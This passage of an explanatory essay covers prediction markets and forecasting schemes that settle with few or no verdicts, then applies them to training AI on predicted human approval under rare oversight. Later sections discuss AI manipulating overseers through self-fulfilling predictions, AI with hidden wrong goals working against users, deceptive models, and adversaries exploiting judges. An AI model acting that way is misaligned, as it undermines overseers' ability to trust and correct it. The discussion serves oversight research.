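Software was initially less successful than people. SCORE paid for three automated systems, one of which was a market of trading bots, and the Center for Open Science reports that none was consistently good at predicting which claims would replicate. Ten teams entered the first round of a later public contest, and none beat a constant answer of 50%, according to the Center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. In the second round, 15 teams entered and each team's best model did. This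 is encouraging for distilled human judgement, which depends on people submitting good automated answers, but the contestants could train their models on earlier replications, and a new jury has no earlier judgements to train on.

Andrew Gelman, the statistician who posted the invitation on his blog, objected to calling replications successes or failures. A failed replication may show that the original study was poor evidence for its claim, but the claim could still be true. SCORE also found that analysts often get different answers from the same data. It gave the data from each of 100 papers to at least five independent analysts. Only 34% of their analyses matched the original result within a narrow margin, though 74% reached the same overall conclusion.

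### Predicting one researcher's conclusions

In 2019 Jacob Lagerros, Ozzie Gooen and colleagues tried a scheme closer to Gooen's example of Samantha and her hundred papers. Their judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books. She picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that Britain's laws favoured industry more than continental Europe's did.

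Van Nostrand spent three minutes on each claim and wrote down a first estimate, a range of probabilities showing where she thought her opinion might end up after ten more hours of research. Nineteen forecasters, mostly people interested in forecasting experiments, then predicted the estimate she would give after about 45 minutes. The organisers paid them a base sum plus a bonus for improving on the group's combined forecast.

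Then Van Nostrand drew eight of the ten claims at random and spent six hours researching them. She could read the sources and models that forecasters had collected, but the organisers first removed any opinions about the answer. Once she had reached her conclusions, she could see the forecasts and change her mind, but she never did.

The forecasters predicted Van Nostrand's considered opinion much better than her own three-minute estimates did. On a logarithmic scale where zero is perfect, their combined forecast scored about −0.5 on average, roughly what someone gets for giving a 70% chance to something that then happens. Her estimates scored about −4, roughly the score for giving a 5% chance to something that then happens.

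That may be less impressive than it sounds. Her first estimates were probably too narrow, and a narrow estimate scores very badly when it is wrong. Combining several people's estimates produces a wider one, even if none of them knows anything about the Industrial Revolution. The organisers suspected that this accounted for most of the improvement. The first two forecasts on each claim provided most of the benefit, although the first person to answer was often one of the best forecasters.

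A second group, online workers paid about $15 an hour, scored about as badly as Van Nostrand's first estimates. They spent less time on the task, and nobody told them whose opinion they were predicting, so it is hard to say whether they lacked skill or information.

The organisers wanted to know whether forecasters could do the job at all and hadn't tried to keep costs down. They estimated that a combined forecast cost 20% more than having Van Nostrand research the claim herself. At that price, forecasts wouldn't save money even if she never judged anything. But if two forecasters are nearly as good as 19, and all of them cost about the same, a forecast from two would cost about an eighth as much as her research.

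They also tested whether the judge, Van Nostrand, was consistent. She spent three more hours on each of two claims, and a week later she answered the other six again from her notes. Her answers changed little, so the forecasters had something stable to predict.

The judging rate was 80%, so this experiment doesn't show how forecasters behave when judging is rare. The organisers pointed out that they could have added 90 more claims without adding to Van Nostrand's work, as long as they raised the rewards to match. Even at 80%, they set the pay slightly wrong and doubled it afterwards because the scoring had been too harsh.

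### Deep Funding: comparing software projects

Deep Funding, which Ethereum's supporters launched to divide donations among software projects, is the main trial of distilled human judgement. In its 2025 version, contestants submitted models that assigned credit across about 4,300 projects, consisting of 34 core projects and the software they depended on. Buterin had promised more than $170,000 for the projects. The contestants competed for $30,000, divided according to each model's share of the final mixture.

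Jurors compared projects two at a time. They said which was more valuable to Ethereum and by how many times. The organisers then compared each model's weights with the jurors' answers. If a juror says that project A is worth m times as much as B, a model that gives them weights a and b has an error of

(ln(a/b) − ln(m))²

where ln is the natural logarithm. The organisers add up these errors over all the comparisons, and a lower total is better. Suppose a juror says that A is worth five times as much as B.

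| Model's weight for A | Model's weight for B | Implied ratio | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2% | 5 | 0 |
| 6% | 2% | 3 | 0.26 |
| 4% | 4% | 1 | 2.59 |
| 2% | 4% | 0.5 | 5.30 |

Because the rule uses logarithms, saying that A is worth five times B has the same effect as saying that B is worth a fifth of A. But the rule also squares the errors, which gives extreme answers a lot of influence. One juror said that Solidity, the main language for writing Ethereum programs, was worth 999 times as much as Remix, a tool for writing them. A model that put the ratio at 30 would have a squared error of 12.3 on that comparison alone, 47 times the one in the second row.

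*Lessons from Building Verdict*, by the developer who later rebuilt the jurors' software, reports that after the organisers reconciled all the comparisons, Solidity received about a quarter of the money. Nobody knows whether the juror intended that, because the software didn't show jurors how their answers would affect the funding.

The first phase collected about 650 comparisons from 45 jurors over nine months, or about 14 each. Jurors disagreed about which project was more valuable 40% of the time, which limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. If a jury splits 72% to 28% on every pair, two jurors picked at random will disagree 40% of the time, and a model that always predicts the majority choice will match a random juror 72% of the time. If some pairs are more controversial than others, even the best possible model will match less often than that.

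The typical juror said that one project was worth five times the other. Yet the weights that best fitted all the answers implied a typical ratio of only 1.8. The developer concluded that jurors exaggerated differences about threefold. Some jurors surely did, but disagreement alone could produce much of this gap. Suppose two thirds of the jurors say that A is worth five times B, and the rest say that B is worth five times A. The ratio of A to B with the lowest total error is the geometric mean of their ratios, which is 1.7. Each juror may be reporting exactly what he believes, in which case teaching jurors to give smaller numbers would shrink the fitted ratio further without bringing them any closer to agreement.

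The first version largely failed for the software underneath the core projects. People were asked to compare the components that a project relies on, but the lists mixed essential components with testing tools and text formatters. These components made up most of the 4,300 projects, so contestants had to assign credit where jurors gave the least guidance. The jury's answers were a reasonable check on the weights of the core projects, but a much weaker check on the rest.

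### Finding people to judge

The developer built a new application, Verdict, in late 2025 for a round covering 98 core projects. It gives jurors short AI-written descriptions of the projects, lets them skip comparisons, and shows them which project an AI model would choose and by what ratio. Jurors liked the descriptions best, since few people know 98 software projects well.

Even so, few people took part. Buterin and the Ethereum Foundation shared the announcement, which brought plenty of visitors, but after about three months roughly 50 people had logged in and 20 had finished the whole process. Most of the data came from jurors whom the programme's leader had contacted personally. Almost all the data on each project's components came from sessions he held with the maintainers, in person or on a call. The developer concluded that the main problem was motivation and that no interface could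 fix it.

Most of the theory addresses how to reward the people who predict the verdicts, through scoring rules and subsidies, rather than how to motivate the jurors who give them. Deep Funding offered predictors a prize but relied mostly on its jurors' goodwill. Expert time is the scarce resource in these schemes, and reducing the number of verdicts doesn't help if the experts won't provide even those.

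The developer suggests funding a project only if someone associated with it completes the jury process. This would bring in people who know the software, but they would have a financial interest in the result. The organisers could reduce the conflict by never showing jurors their own project. That wouldn't work for judging a project's components, because its maintainers are the experts on them.

Verdict also weakens the random draw. Jurors first choose the three projects they consider most valuable, then get seven random ones, any of which they can swap for another random one. The developer wanted more data on the projects likely to get the most money, which makes sense if the aim is to divide the money well. But the jurors' answers aren't a fair sample, and the organisers can't correct for this by weighting them, because nobody knows how likely each comparison was to come up.

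The AI suggestions are a bigger concern. For components, Verdict shows maintainers a table of weights that an AI has already filled in, and they change whatever they disagree with. In the early sessions, they might correct four to seven of the 70 entries. Checking a list is much easier than starting from nothing, and the maintainers did add things the AI didn't know, such as a component's role in future work. But it's hard to tell whether they left the other entries alone because they agreed or because they had no strong opinion.

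The organisers have also opened prediction markets on how the money should be divided, and they use the jurors' data to settle them. This tests the central idea in live grant-making, with real bets and partial judging. However, the AI weights that maintainers see are also the starting prices in the markets on components. If a maintainer changes five entries out of 70, the other 65 verdicts match the starting prices exactly, even if nobody has thought about them. A trader who correctly bets against an AI weight will then lose money unless the maintainer notices the same mistake. The organisers could check the prices by asking a few maintainers to fill in the table from scratch.

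### Trials on social media and fake accounts

No forum seems to have published results from a trial of Buterin's or Christiano's moderation schemes. Deep Funding's organisers have run one contest on the related problem of spotting people who use many cryptocurrency wallets to pose as many people. Two companies supplied more than 10,000 wallets, each labelled with a probability of being fake, and contestants built models to predict the labels. The $20,000 in prizes depended partly on the models' scores and partly on how well contestants explained their methods. The sponsors can use the models on other wallets, but a good score shows only that a model agrees with the companies' labels. If the labels are wrong about a certain kind of honest user, a high-scoring model will probably repeat the mistake.

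In 2025 the organisers were also looking for partners for a trial on X, formerly Twitter. Users there can attach a correcting note to a misleading post if enough people who usually disagree find the note helpful. The organisers said that the average wait for a note was five hours, and that only about a tenth of the posts for which users request a note ever get one. They proposed a contest to predict which posts would get notes, so that people could review the most likely ones first, perhaps within half an hour. X's own process would show two days later which predictions were right. This would give contestants thousands of verdicts without extra judging, enough to separate skill from luck quickly. But the trial would not test how contestants behave when most of their predictions are never checked.

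## Could the market be settled without any deliberation at all?

Deep Funding's organisers struggled to find people to judge even a small sample of questions. Some economists and computer scientists have looked for ways to do without verdicts altogether, by paying each forecaster according to how her answers compare with other people's. They call this peer prediction.

A similar method is already in use. UMA's coin holders earn money by voting with the majority, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, reports that UMA's system and a similar one called Kleros have settled billions of dollars. Neither system guarantees that honest voting pays best, which is what theorists want a scheme to do.

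### Paying two readers to agree

Suppose Ann and Ben read the same paper and each report whether it is sound. In their field 90% of papers are sound, and each reader gets it right 80% of the time, independently of the other. The organisers pay each of them a dollar if their reports match.

Ann finds what looks like a flaw in a paper. Because most papers are sound, there is still a 69% chance that this one is, and a 62% chance that Ben will call it sound. She therefore does better to write "sound" and not mention the flaw.

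In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed fixing this by turning Ann's report into a forecast of Ben's. If she writes "flawed", the organisers enter a 62% chance that Ben will write "sound", and if she writes "sound", they enter 78%. They pay her by the quadratic rule, with Ben's report in place of the verdict. As long as Ben is honest, 62% is the right forecast when Ann has found a flaw, so she gains nearly three cents on average by reporting it. To work out these forecasts, the organisers have to know how common sound papers are and how reliable the readers are.

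Unfortunately, Ann and Ben can earn more by not reading at all. If Ben writes "sound" on every paper, Ann should do the same. Each then earns 95 cents per paper, compared with 81 cents if both read carefully and report honestly. Game theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because neither reader can gain by changing only their own answers, and the answers contain no information about the papers.

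Later designs remove the reward for blanket agreement. One pays two people according to how often their reports on the same paper match, minus how often their reports on different papers match. If Ann and Ben always write "sound", the two rates are equal and they earn nothing. If they read honestly, their reports match 68% of the time on the same paper and 61.5% of the time on different papers, so each earns 6.5 cents per paper on average.

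Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that people can still coordinate on something easy to see, such as length or grammatical mistakes when students grade each other's essays. Ann and Ben might write "sound" whenever a paper's title has an even number of letters, so that their reports always match. If half of all titles do, the reports would match 50% of the time by chance, and each of them earns 50 cents per paper instead of 6.5. Gao and colleagues proved that no scheme can rule this out if it relies only on participants' reports and the organisers don't know in advance how honest reports would be distributed. Participants were honest in some of the experiments they cite, but in another they colluded on uninformative answers.

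### A market that settles on its last forecast

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that needs no verdict. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. The organisers then pay each trader for moving the price towards the last forecast, except the last few, who get a flat fee. In effect, a Yes share pays the closing price, without the rounding to 0 or 1 that makes settlement by average price so harmful. With Hanson's market maker and b = 100, a trader who moves the price from 50 to 70 cents makes about $17 if the market closes at 80 cents and loses about $26 if it closes at 30.

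The closing time is random because the last trader sets everyone else's pay, and she shouldn't know she is the last. If the organisers want about 40 scored traders and 10 on the flat fee, they give the market a 2% chance of closing after each forecast. Each trader then has an 18% chance of getting the flat fee.

Srinivasan and colleagues argue that forecasting the crowd is the same as forecasting the answer if later traders are honest and well informed. This is their reply to the objection that traders will forecast the crowd and ignore the answer. Suppose a trader puts the chance of yes at 70%. If the answer is yes, later traders' evidence will push the price close to a dollar, and if it is no, they will push it close to zero. On average she expects the market to close at 70 cents, so 70% is also her best forecast of the crowd.

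This fails if too few people trade after her. In Srinivasan and colleagues' example, the price starts at 50%. Ann's evidence could lead her to believe either 49% or 99%, and it leads her to 49%. The next trader knows almost nothing. If Ann reports 49%, the next trader says about the same, and she scores −0.69 on a logarithmic scale where zero is perfect. If she reports 99%, the next trader believes her and repeats it, and she scores about −0.06, because two confident forecasts that agree score better than two unsure ones. With enough informed traders after her, the price would return to what the evidence supports, and the lie would lose her money.

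Their formula gives a number of later traders that is always enough to keep the closing price a trader should expect close to her own belief, whatever she reports. The figures below are for keeping it within one percentage point.

| How often each trader's evidence points to the right answer | Later traders needed |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 11 |
| 70% | 45 |
| 60% | 149 |

A market on one scientific paper would rarely attract 45 people who had each learned something different about it. AI traders are easier to find, but they tend to make the same mistakes, and the formula assumes that traders' errors are independent.

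The proof that honesty is an equilibrium also assumes the following about traders:

- They are perfectly rational, don't mind risk, and know this about each other.
- They start from the same beliefs, including beliefs about what each piece of evidence would mean.
- Different evidence always leads a trader to a different forecast, so the others can work out what she saw.
- Everyone knows something useful, but nobody's evidence comes close to settling the question.

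Only the last of these goes beyond what theorists usually assume about ordinary prediction markets. But an ordinary market can survive some failures of the theory because it still pays whoever the verdict shows was right. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) considers using a market settled without any deliberation to decide which arguments are relevant to a claim. Brown and McCormick doubt that traders start from the same beliefs. If two camps interpret the same evidence differently, a trader from one camp may have her pay set by someone from the other, and honesty is then no longer generally her best policy. They also point out that anonymous trading weakens the flat-fee rule, because the organisers can identify the last ten trades but can't tell whether ten people made them.

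The market discourages laziness better than Ann and Ben's arrangement did. If all the traders repeated the same forecast, only the first could earn anything, because the others wouldn't move the price. This removes the temptation to repeat a forecast if evidence is free, as the model assumes. But if reading the paper costs an honest trader more than she can expect to earn, she will prefer to do nothing and earn nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the cost of research to future work, and they consider empirical tests the most important next step.

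### Predicting the other team

Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested a simpler scheme on people in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). The scheme divides forecasters with strong track records into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each forecaster more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. They meant it for questions like how many lives a mask mandate would save, which nobody can observe directly because the same year can't happen both with and without the mandate.

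Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might work. If every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on. But teams could also agree on a less accurate answer. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, none of them would gain by giving a different number from the others. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna will do the careful modelling no matter what, they have to do it too in order to match her answer.

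The scheme also gives forecasters a reason to ignore evidence that the other team won't find, such as an untranslated article. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. The person who finds it would still have to convince enough teammates to move the median.

In the main experiment, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, about four weeks ahead. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, a second competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win prizes only by luck. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the controls. On a fuller measure that included uncertainty ranges, forecasters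 paid for accuracy did slightly better than those paid for matching the panel.

This is good evidence that people will work hard to predict what skilled forecasters think. It is weaker evidence that a group can stay honest on its own, because the organisers offered the superforecasters prizes based on the real outcomes. The people trying to match the superforecasters therefore knew that those forecasters had a reason to be accurate.

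A second study had no such anchor. In August 2020 two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how 13 policies would change the number. Forecasters were paid for predicting the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for the policies' effects in 2020. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and the rest said they sometimes hadn't.

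The teams' combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, but the country reported almost 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but the actual number had passed 316,000 by the end of September. The 2020 death count was within the range they had considered plausible, but their agreement on policies did not indicate how far off either forecast would be. The policy ranking is harder to check. Later studies agreed with the teams that banning large gatherings did relatively little. Several found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy, though the order they considered was stricter than many real ones.

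### Does agreement help if there are also spot checks?

An organiser who can afford only a few verdicts might pay participants for accuracy on the judged questions and for agreement with one another on the rest. Gao and colleagues found that paying for agreement can make honesty harder to sustain than leaving the other questions unrewarded.

Suppose a student is grading an essay, and reading it properly takes effort she values at $1. If the teacher checks the essay, a careful grade earns her $10 more than one based on a glance at the grammar. If the teacher doesn't check, every student gets the same flat payment. So she should read carefully if the chance of a check is above 10%, whatever her classmates do.

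Now suppose the teacher replaces the flat payment with a reward for agreement, and the whole class is grading by grammar. On an unchecked essay, a careful student earns, say, $2 less than one who goes along with the class. With a chance p of a check, she will read carefully only if

10p > 1 + 2(1 − p)

and the teacher has to check more than 25% of essays. The teacher could instead leave the lazy habit possible and check often enough that a careful class earns more than a lazy one. This also takes at least as many checks as the flat payment does, because students who grade by grammar always agree and careful readers sometimes don't.

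Gao and colleagues proved that, under conditions they consider natural, the same is true of every peer-prediction scheme they knew of that doesn't require knowing in advance how reports are distributed. They had also used spot checks with flat payments in a large class over three years and found that this combination worked well. In a market on considered judgments, a refund is the equivalent of the flat payment.

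The result depends on what the organiser is trying to prevent. In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the claim in Gao and colleagues' subtitle that "peer-prediction makes things worse". They let people choose how hard to work, rather than only between full effort and none, and look for the cheapest way to keep people working when payments can't be negative. In simulations by two of these researchers, peer prediction responded to effort about as well as random checks on 20% of tasks, provided people were already working reasonably hard.

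Both results can be right. Xu and colleagues assume people honestly report what they see, and ask whether someone in a hard-working group would gain by working a little less. Gao and colleagues ask what it takes to make honesty more attractive than a shortcut the whole group could share. Agreement payments could therefore help a forum whose members already take the questions seriously, but harm one whose members have found a shortcut.

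### What a few verdicts add

Forecasters can also share a mistake without being lazy. Suppose traders put the chance that Samantha will approve a paper at 60%, but one trader knows from Samantha's past reviews that it is 30%. The market maker has b = 100, and no one else will change their mind. If the organisers settle by the closing price, and the trader moves the price to 30 cents but the crowd pushes it back to 60, the trader loses about $19. If the organisers instead judge a random 1% of questions and refund trades on the rest, the trader gains about 18 cents on average from the same trade.

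Eighteen cents isn't much, but she is better off correcting the price than leaving it alone, and a larger subsidy would increase her reward. If the organisers combine the methods, judging 1% of questions and settling the others by the closing price, she again loses money, almost $19 on average. They would have to judge more than 51% of questions for her to profit from the correction. So if organisers can afford to judge any questions, they should normally refund the trades on the others.

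Verdicts also show how accurate the forecasts are, which agreement between teams can't do. Two teams can agree because both are right or because both have read the same misleading article, and an outsider can't tell which from how closely they agree.

A few verdicts can give many people a reason to be honest, without relying on agreement alone. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by Luca de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in layers. Teachers check the top layer, and each student below is rewarded by comparison with students higher up. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, as long as the checks give the top layer enough reason to be careful. The organisers of a self-resolving market can similarly put trusted people last, so that everyone before them has a reason to predict what they will say. But if the trusted people study the question carefully, the market again involves deliberation.

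Settling without verdicts makes most sense when a useful verdict can't arrive in time. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for questions about threats to humanity's survival, where feedback comes too slowly to reward anyone. Reciprocal scoring could also suit Hanson's markets on what historians will think a century from now, if traders won't wait that long. Settling without verdicts also makes sense when the available judges know much less than the forecasters. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scored language models' answers by peer prediction, without access to correct answers. Training deceptive models on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers made them more accurate, and the method resisted deception better as the gap in ability between the models widened.

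Cost alone is a weaker reason to skip deliberation, because organisers can judge fewer questions or choose a cheaper deliberation. Even reciprocal scoring relies on earlier verdicts. Karger and colleagues could trust their superforecasters to take the questions seriously because the forecasters had proved accurate in tournaments settled by real events. An organiser with questions about the next century could choose forecasters by first testing them on similar questions that a panel can judge this year.

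## How could an AI be trained to predict reflective approval in this way?

So far the forecasters have been people, or programs trading to make money. AI developers can use the same arrangement to train a model. They don't have to pay it, because they can adjust it directly so that it would have scored better. They might want it to predict reflective approval, meaning what a person would approve of after careful thought rather than at first sight. A person has time for careful thought if she rates two AI answers a week, but not if she rates hundreds a day.

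### From payouts to training signals

A language model's output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In supervised learning, developers give the model an example, compare the model's prediction with the right answer (the label), and change the parameters slightly to make the error smaller. Most parts of the market have a counterpart in supervised learning.

| In the market | In training |
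| --- | --- |
| A question | A proposed action or answer |
| The price | The model's prediction r of the chance of approval |
| The verdict on a judged question | A training label v |
| The payout | The training signal, based on the error (v − r)² |
| A refund on an unjudged question | No change to the model |

After each verdict, training pushes r towards v, and the push is proportional to the gap between them. If r = 0.81, a no pushes it down by 0.81 units and a yes pushes it up by 0.19. Suppose the real chance of approval is 70%. Then the yeses push r up by 0.13 on average and the noes push it down by 0.24, so it drifts downwards. In general, if the real chance is p and the developers judge a share q of all decisions, the average push per decision is

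q(p − r)

This is also a trader's expected profit on a Yes share under a refund rule, with r in place of the price. Traders stop buying when the price reaches p, and training stops moving the prediction at the same point. With a low judging rate, the model learns less per decision, but its prediction ends up in the same place. If the developers judge some decisions more often than others for reasons that aren't in the model's input, they can divide each push by that decision's chance of being judged, just as market organisers can divide payouts.

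### One assistant and 10,000 decisions

Suppose a small charity has an AI assistant that handles its letters, purchases and minor grants, and makes 10,000 decisions a year. A supplier offers a 20% discount if the charity pays for a year in advance. The assistant predicts how likely the trustees would be to approve of each of three replies: 0.64 for accepting, 0.55 for refusing and 0.81 for proposing quarterly payments. It sends the third reply at once.

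After every 100 decisions, a random draw picks one for judgment. If it picks the reply to the supplier, a trustee spends two hours on it. She reads the contract, looks up the supplier's accounts, asks another AI what could go wrong, and decides whether the reply was a good one. The developers use her verdict as a label to adjust the assistant. Over the year this takes 200 hours, while judging every decision would take 20,000. On the other 9,900 decisions, the charity relies on the assistant's predictions.

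The trustee shouldn't see the 0.81, for the same reason that jurors shouldn't see market prices. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* makes this a condition for safe training. The people who produce the label may look at whatever the AI was asked about, but they must not see its prediction until they finish. Otherwise the AI could learn to make predictions that come true because people read them.

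Unlike the sponsor of a decision market, the trustee can also judge a reply that the assistant didn't send, since deliberating about a refusal takes two hours whether or not the assistant refused. The charity should get a few extra verdicts on unsent replies, because an assistant that wrongly predicts that trustees dislike refusals will rarely refuse, and verdicts on the replies it does send will do little to correct the mistake.

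### An overseer who is seldom consulted

Christiano calls this kind of system "approval-directed". In his example, a human called Hugh oversees an AI called Arthur. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimated rating. *Abstract approval-direction* compares this with the more familiar plan of writing down a goal and building an AI to pursue it.

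Christiano favors approval partly because it requires less of people. To check a goal for a very powerful AI, they might have to decide which distant futures would be good. Hugh only has to rate actions, and for that he needs to know only what Arthur knows. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond and Arthur can't tell which. Hugh could find out by investigating for long enough, but he can give Arthur sensible guidance without doing so.

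Christiano also expects mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do careless work, and Hugh will probably notice. An AI with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, might work hard against its users and hide the problem. But Arthur's decisions can't be better than Hugh's judgment. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that look good to Hugh, even if other moves would win.

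Yes-or-no approval can also mislead an approval-directed AI. Christiano imagines Arthur approaching a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, while Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh approves only of the best action, Arthur expects a 99% chance of approval for crossing and 1% for taking a detour, so he crosses. Hugh should instead rate actions on a scale, for example 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for an unnecessary detour and 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99, which is lower than the detour's. The quadratic rule also works with these ratings, because a predictor gets the best expected score by reporting the average rating it expects.

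In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano explains how rarely Hugh would need to be involved. Before each decision, the system flips a biased coin that comes up heads perhaps 0.001% of the time. On heads, it consults a human, whose answer may arrive long after the decision. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, the system acts on its prediction of what the human would say if it came up heads. At that rate, the assistant would consult the charity's trustees about once every ten years.

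He gives two reasons for not reducing the chance to zero. First, people who are never consulted forget what they are supposed to do, although one person could stay in practice by reviewing a few decisions a day from a warehouse with thousands of machines. Second, the system needs examples to learn from, and how many depends on how well it understands people in general. An AI that has heard someone ask for care with some boxes can guess that she would object to dropping them, without seeing many examples of dropped boxes. A weaker system might need regular verdicts, but many similar systems could share them.

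Because the human is so rarely needed, she can think for hours about a decision that the machine made in seconds. Christiano mentions that a whole democracy could take her place. To test whether the machine should be making the decisions, he also proposes recording the circumstances of some real decisions, deliberating at length on each, and seeing whether an AI or a person deciding at normal speed predicts the results better. If the AI does, he thinks the objection to automated decisions becomes much weaker. He would apply this even to the worry that autonomous weapons will violate human rights, though he is more afraid that such weapons will make killing cheap.

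The draw has to come after the decision. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* points out that if the AI can't predict which decisions people will judge, it can't tell those decisions from the rest, so an AI that does well on the judged decisions must also do well on the others. Christiano presents this as a stricter version of what careful developers already do when they keep collecting labels after releasing a system. He considers it overkill in most cases and would be surprised if anyone ever needed a cryptographically secure random number to choose training examples, but he wanted to know whether an affordable method would still work for extremely capable systems.

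In a more concrete version of the proposal, Christiano trains the AI on approval directly. A human reviews a small share of the AI's actions and scores them from −1 to 1, and the AI learns to choose actions that would score highly if she reviewed them. Like the author of the paper under review, the AI benefits from a favourable verdict whether or not it is deserved, whereas a trader benefits from forecasting the verdict correctly. Christiano therefore considers it critical that the human has other AI systems look for faults in the proposed action before she scores it. These helpers are trained in the same way, and people would use each generation to judge a slightly more capable one.

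His bets between Alice and Bob were likewise meant for delegating decisions to very intelligent machines, where only the overseer's time is precious.

Gooen lists a similar use for his evaluation scheme, in which an AI recommends decisions to a human, who challenges some of them, either at random or because they look doubtful. He also suggests training AI systems on people's moral judgments, for example to guide self-driving cars. He expects the hard part to be getting people to agree on how to reach a verdict on a moral question. Once they agree, he thinks extending the verdicts to many more cases would be fairly straightforward.

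### Arguing until the prediction stops moving

In these proposals, the AI has to guess which considerations a long deliberation would turn up. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, suggested in *AI safety via market making* (2020) that a second AI could search for them. One model, the predictor, forecasts what a human will believe about a question at the end of the procedure. The other, the adversary, then writes the argument that would move the human's opinion furthest from that forecast. The predictor reads the argument and updates its forecast, and the two take turns until the forecast stops changing. The human then gives her final opinion, which is the training label for all the predictor's forecasts.

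Hubinger got the idea from a trader who can influence the event he is betting on. Suppose Yes shares cost 60 cents and the trader has $60. He knows one argument that would raise the chance of yes to 75% and another that would lower it to 30%. He can buy 100 Yes shares and make the first argument, after which his shares will be worth $75, or buy 150 No shares at 40 cents and make the second, after which they will be worth $105. He chooses the second because it moves the probability further. If such a trader can't find any profitable argument, the price must already reflect all the arguments he could make.

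After training, the developers throw away the adversary and keep the predictor. If training has worked, the predictor can predict what the human would think after hearing every relevant argument, without anyone having to make those arguments. The charity's assistant might give quarterly payments only a 0.4 chance of approval because it predicts that someone would bring up the supplier's debts.

The adversary must choose each argument only for its immediate effect. Hubinger's scheme resembles an earlier one by Katja Grace, which gets information out of a liar by paying him whenever he changes your mind. Christiano had concluded that this wouldn't work, because a patient liar would divide his information into tiny pieces to earn more. Hubinger proposes training an adversary that doesn't plan beyond a single step, and using the predictor to help check this. He thinks it is easier to detect whether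 a model plans ahead at all than how far ahead it plans.

Hubinger compares his scheme with debate, in which two AIs argue for different answers in front of a human judge. A debate brings out the best arguments for two positions, whereas his adversary can argue for any position that might persuade the human. One reader replied that debate can handle much harder questions, such as the sum of 1,000 numbers when the human can add only two at a time. In a debate, the AIs can dispute the sum of half the list, then of half of that half, and reach a single number in about ten steps. Hubinger's adversary can't usefully tell the human what half the list adds up to, because the human has no reason to believe it, so the human needs to see about a thousand small additions.

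Hubinger's solution was to let the adversary quote the predictor's own answers for the two halves. Once the predictor is right about short lists, the adversary can use those answers to expose its mistakes on longer ones. The reader objected that answers can support each other in a circle. If the predictor says that 2 + 5 = 8, the adversary could use this to persuade the human that 8 − 5 = 2, then use that to defend the first answer. With lists of numbers, the human can avoid this by accepting only arguments from shorter lists to longer ones. It's much less clear what would correspond to a shorter list for a question like whether the charity treated an applicant fairly.

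The forecast might also never settle if there is always another argument that would change the human's mind. If it does settle, that may be because she finds the false arguments more convincing than the true ones. Hubinger hoped to reduce this risk by letting the adversary question earlier versions of itself and expose their lies. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) has since adapted market making for groups of language-model agents.

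### One AI in charge, or many under a jury?

Buterin and Devansh Mehta, who leads work on AI and public funding at the Ethereum Foundation, want many AIs to compete to predict the verdicts. Mehta fears that every company will end up with a single AI trained on its executives' data, which only a core team could change, and that employees will have to hope it approves their projects and promotions. He proposes instead that anyone be able to submit a model. The executives would make some of the decisions, and the models that best predicted those decisions would make the rest. Mehta compares the single AI to a monopoly government, which people have to fight to improve, and the competing AIs to vegetable sellers, whose customers can go elsewhere when prices rise.

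The idea fits well with rare judging because the same verdicts can score any number of models. If five models predict the trustees' approval of every reply, the charity can compare them all using the same 100 verdicts. It can also combine the models, as in distilled human judgement, and replace one that gets worse. If the trustees had only one assistant and found that it predicted them badly, they would have nothing to replace it with.

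But 100 verdicts a year are too few to reveal small differences between models. In the earlier example, it took 780 verdicts to tell two forecasters apart. The charity would need nearly eight years to collect that many, and by then both models would be long out of date. Competition would help the charity avoid clearly bad models, but not identify the best of the good ones.

Competition also doesn't improve the verdicts. Mehta's examples include decisions about whom to lay off or promote. Competing models would imitate the executives' judgments more accurately, but that would do little to help employees who think the executives are unfair. Those employees would benefit more from a say in who sits on the jury.

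Using several models creates another problem, which a reader of *Counterfactual Oracles* pointed out. Each developer may hide its own model's predictions on the cases used for training, but the other models' predictions on those cases could still be public. If several trusted models predict that a company's shares will fall today, people may sell, and every model will seem right. A trustee could likewise avoid looking at one model's forecast but read another's. The charity can prevent this by using the same draw for all the models and hiding all their predictions on the chosen questions until the verdicts are in.

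### Measuring the error with the same verdicts

The charity can also use its 100 verdicts to estimate what share of all 10,000 decisions the trustees would approve of. Suppose the assistant's predictions average 0.80 across all the decisions and 0.78 across the 100 judged ones, but the trustees approved of only 70 of those 100.

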